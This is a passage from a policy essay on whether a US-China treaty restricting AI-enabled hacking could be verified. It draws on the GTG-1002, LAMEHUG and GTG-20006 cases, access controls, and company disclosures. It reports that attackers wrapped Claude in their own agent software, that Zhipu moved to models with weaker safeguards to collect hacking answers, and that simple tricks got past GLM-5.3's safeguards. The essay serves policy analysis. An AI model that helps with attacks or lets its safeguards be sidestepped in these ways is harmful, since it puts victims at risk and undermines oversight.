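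The inspectors would have to run each model on hacking tests, since they would learn little by reading the weights. They would also have to search the training records for signs that its developers had trained it to attack, such as large collections of exploits. They could also compare a model with its published original to see whether anyone had fine-tuned it.

### What the inspectors would have found

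In the GTG-1002 case, inspectors in China would have had no model to test. The hackers worked for China, but they used Claude over the internet, and their wrapper was ordinary software. Inspectors looking for the weights would have had to go to Anthropic, in the United States, where they would have found a general-purpose model that any programmer can pay to use.

Inspecting the model used by the LAMEHUG malware would not have required a site visit, because it was a Qwen model whose weights Alibaba publishes. Anyone could have downloaded the weights and confirmed that it was a standard model for writing code. The only AI-related material in Russia might have been a short program containing two requests in English.

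GTG-20006 also used Claude, so its offices would have held no model weights. A thorough search might have found custom malware, a phishing platform and the group's "skills" files. The skills files would have been the most revealing, since they describe the agents' tasks in ordinary language. But they are neither weights nor training records, and a hacker can quickly delete them.

The inspectors would probably have asked about other models. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, published on 10 August 2026, announced GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model made for security work. In China, they might have examined the records of Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's researchers turned public lists of vulnerabilities into hacking puzzles and collected an American model's solutions before releasing the open-weight model GLM-5.3.

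Both companies could say that their models are for defence. The training records might not show whether this is true, because finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit. The inspectors would have missed three real operations while questioning the companies about two publicly announced products.

Inspections could still discourage a state from training its own attack model in a large data centre. They would work less well against fine-tuning, which needs far less hardware and is easier to hide.

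One improvement would be to test models inside wrappers. *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, a November 2025 memo on GTG-1002 from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, recommended this kind of testing. It notes that Claude Code could not have run the operation without the hackers' added software. Such tests would give the inspectors a better idea of what a model makes possible, but would not reveal a wrapper a spy agency had kept secret.

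The European Union's AI Act has a similar weakness, although it does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that rules built around individual models or systems will probably miss risks that arise when people use agents. Several companies may each supply part of an agent, and they doubt that requiring providers to disclose information can deal with responsibility divided this way.

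### Rules about use, identity and reporting

The two states could instead regulate what people do with AI. The table shows how four rules would probably have worked in the three cases.

| Rule | GTG-1002 | LAMEHUG | GTG-20006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect weights and training records | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Ban the use of AI in hacking | Broken, on the evidence of Anthropic's logs | Broken, on the evidence of the malware | Broken, on the evidence of Anthropic's logs |
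| Check customers' identities | Might have delayed the group | Little effect if the access tokens were stolen | Might have delayed the group |
| Require providers to report misuse | A report within weeks | Probably no records to report | A report, perhaps after months of activity |

The effect of a ban on use would depend on whether "offensive operations" included espionage. All three groups were stealing information, so a ban that exempted spying would have allowed everything they are publicly known to have done. A ban that covered spying would be much harder to negotiate. In 2015 China and the United States promised not to hack companies for commercial advantage, but their agreement did not cover ordinary espionage.

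Identity checks would make it harder to open many accounts, as GTG-1002 did. An intelligence service could respond by using front companies or paying people to lend their names. A well-funded organisation can also replace lost accounts quickly. Anthropic says that when it banned nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts used by the Chinese company Alibaba, Alibaba quickly moved its requests to a second pool of accounts. Those accounts relied on disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards, which would help less if providers checked government identity documents.

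A reporting rule would have worked best against GTG-1002, because Anthropic detected the group and had records of its requests. Anthropic took about two months to publish its findings, and a treaty could set a deadline for such reports. But a deadline would not help with an operation that the provider never noticed. The rule would also have to specify who receives the reports. If an American company reported only to the US government, China would hear of the evidence through an accusation from a rival.

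### Company disclosures as treaty evidence

Companies' published reports on hackers are the closest thing to a monitoring system, but they would be weak evidence in a treaty dispute. They are mostly voluntary, and companies choose which cases to include. A state that never appears in them may be complying with the agreement, hiding its activity well or using a model that nobody monitors.

An accused state also cannot examine the AI company's logs. Just Security's January 2026 article *The Era of AI-Orchestrated Hacking Has Begun* praises Anthropic's openness about GTG-1002 but notes that some experts wanted more detail, such as sample prompts. A company that released everything would expose data stolen from the victims and help other hackers avoid detection. A neutral body could examine the logs in private, but both states and the company would have to trust it.

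The companies have interests of their own. Anthropic, for example, supports limits on chip exports to China. Even if every company were scrupulous, the reports would cover the two sides unequally, because most come from American AI developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the states they name are mostly China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. No American developer appears to have published a case in which an American agency used its model to hack someone. China claimed that the NSA used AI agents against the Asian Winter Games, but it gave even less evidence than Anthropic did for GTG-1002.

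The United States could not easily fill the gaps with its own evidence. In February 2026, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) wrote that the government had no systematic way to tell whether an attack had relied on new AI capabilities or on conventional methods. An article in Lawfare proposes an independent AI Security Review Board, with full-time members from government, industry and civil society, to investigate such incidents. That could make American findings more credible, but China would still have reason to distrust a board that included American officials.

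A treaty body would also need to know whether a state was responsible. By contrast, under an American government memo described by Just Security, private companies are presumed free to carry out cyber operations against a foreign criminal group unless American intelligence can clearly connect it to a foreign government. A group like the one in Changsha, whose employer is unknown, could therefore escape blame under a treaty and still be attacked as a criminal gang.

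### What companies and governments have done

These cases have so far led more to hearings and proposals than to binding rules. Congress questioned Anthropic about GTG-1002 on 17 December 2025, but no treaty or law adopted in 2026 appears to cite GTG-1002, LAMEHUG or GTG-20006. American policy has also moved towards using AI agents. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* points out that the national cyber strategy of 6 March 2026 promised to "rapidly adopt and promote agentic AI" for network defence and disruption.

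Companies have meanwhile limited access to their strongest hacking models. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. OpenAI followed in August with two levels of access for approved defenders. OpenAI requires identity checks, monitoring and legal promises about use, and from 1 September individual users also had to have hardware security keys, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing*. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that, days before the August announcement, OpenAI had delayed another model, Astra, because it reached "critical" hacking abilities in safety tests.

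A privacy policy that took effect on 8 July 2026 lets Anthropic ask users of its free and paid consumer plans for identity documents and biometric data. The policy does not apply to business subscriptions, according to Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use*. A hacking group might therefore avoid the checks by subscribing through a front company.

The American government intervened more forcefully in June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreigner access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. The department lifted the restriction on 30 June. Woodward and Rogoyski see GTG-1002 as part of the background, but write that the reported trigger for the order was the models' ability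 to find serious flaws on their own.

Companies and governments also share more information about hackers. Anthropic says it passed intelligence to authorities and industry partners, where appropriate, in the cases it published in September 2026. IAPS's *Detecting Offensive Cyber Agents* proposes ways to collect evidence without a provider's help, such as decoy computers that attract attacking agents and record what they do. It also suggests a common format for alerts. A decoy can record an attack whichever model the hackers use, but it may not reveal who sent the agent.

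### Pushing users to less guarded models

Restrictions on one model may lead users to switch to another. According to Anthropic, Zhipu first tried to copy Claude Fable's hacking skills by collecting its answers as training data. Fable's safeguards thwarted the attempt, so Zhipu's employees switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, specifically because they thought these models had weaker safeguards. The other company's model supplied most of the answers, and Opus mainly graded them.

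Zhipu was trying to copy a capability, so the case does not directly show how a hacking group would react. The evidence also comes from Anthropic, a competitor. But it suggests that strict safeguards on one product achieve less when other products with similar abilities are easier to exploit. Zhipu later released GLM-5.3, though Anthropic does not say how much of the model's hacking ability came from the copied answers.

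In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues found that simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same tricks failed against the safeguarded Claude models they tested. Z.ai had added several protections to GLM-5.3, including software to screen risky requests, and delayed releasing the weights because of the risk of hacking. Critics told Baptista and Chen that such protections are harder to enforce once people can download a model and alter it.

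Restrictions also push defenders away from commercial models. In July 2026 Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an earlier Zhipu model, against an intruder after a commercial model refused to help, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). The intruder was probably AI from OpenAI, which disclosed that month that models it was testing with reduced safeguards had got into Hugging Face's systems. Axios reported that many other defenders were also getting frequent refusals.

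Some users have no approved access to the strongest models. In *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity*, Gorsky (2026) complained that no African government, network operator or university had access to Mythos. The June shutdown also gave foreign customers a reason to doubt American suppliers. In *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine*, Shen (2026) described it as an opportunity for Zhipu.

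How much a hacker loses by switching models depends on how much the models differ in capability. In July 2026, British and American government testers gave the open-weight model Kimi K3 ten attempts at attacking a simulated company network, and it completed the attack once. The strongest closed models, with their safeguards turned off, succeeded six or seven times in ten. A patient attacker can make up for some of that difference by trying again. If Kimi K3 had a 10% chance each time and the attempts were independent, it would have a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. On a real network, each failure would also give the defenders another chance to notice the attack.

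When hackers run an open-weight model themselves, no provider keeps records of its use. For a treaty, that loss of evidence could matter more than the hackers' loss of skill.

### Access, defence and promises that are hard to verify

Supporters of access controls can reply that even a temporary delay is valuable because it gives defenders time to fix flaws before hackers get equally capable models. But the delay is short. AISI estimated that the best open-weight models in mid-2026 were four to seven months behind the closed ones in hacking, compared with six to ten months for models released in 2025. Defenders have also been slow to use the time. By September, software makers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws that Mythos had found, according to the security researcher Patrick Garrity.

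The January article in Just Security argues for combining controls with stronger defences. Ideally, it says, the United States would strengthen its safeguards and China would require more of its own developers. Parallel rules would address displacement better than restrictions by one company or country, although they could not recall model weights already downloaded.

Other analysts put more weight on defence. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) read the warning as an admission that governments can no longer keep such capabilities from malicious actors. In *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wants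 Congress to promote security checks across government and civilian networks and to fund help for small businesses and local utilities.

Defence has the advantage that it requires no verification abroad. An updated server is safer whether the attacker uses Claude, Qwen or no AI at all. But hospitals, schools and small utilities often cannot afford good security. Deterrence through the threat of punishment is harder to apply to these cases because it requires convincing attribution and because states have long tolerated a good deal of spying.

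The March article in Just Security, based on an IAPS report, concludes that a complete ban on highly autonomous hacking agents is unlikely to succeed because the agents would be too valuable to states and earlier attempts at cyber arms control have made little progress. It proposes narrower commitments instead. States would promise not to use such agents against the systems that control nuclear weapons, and would confirm that existing norms against attacking critical infrastructure and civilians also apply to agents. In the United States, senior officials would have to approve high-risk operations.

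Inspectors could not verify promises about targets by examining a model's weights either. But these promises have one practical advantage over promises about models, because the victim holds some of the evidence. A government whose power grid fails can examine its own computers without asking a foreign laboratory for access. It would still have to work out who was responsible, and an intruder who got into a nuclear command system and did nothing might leave little evidence.
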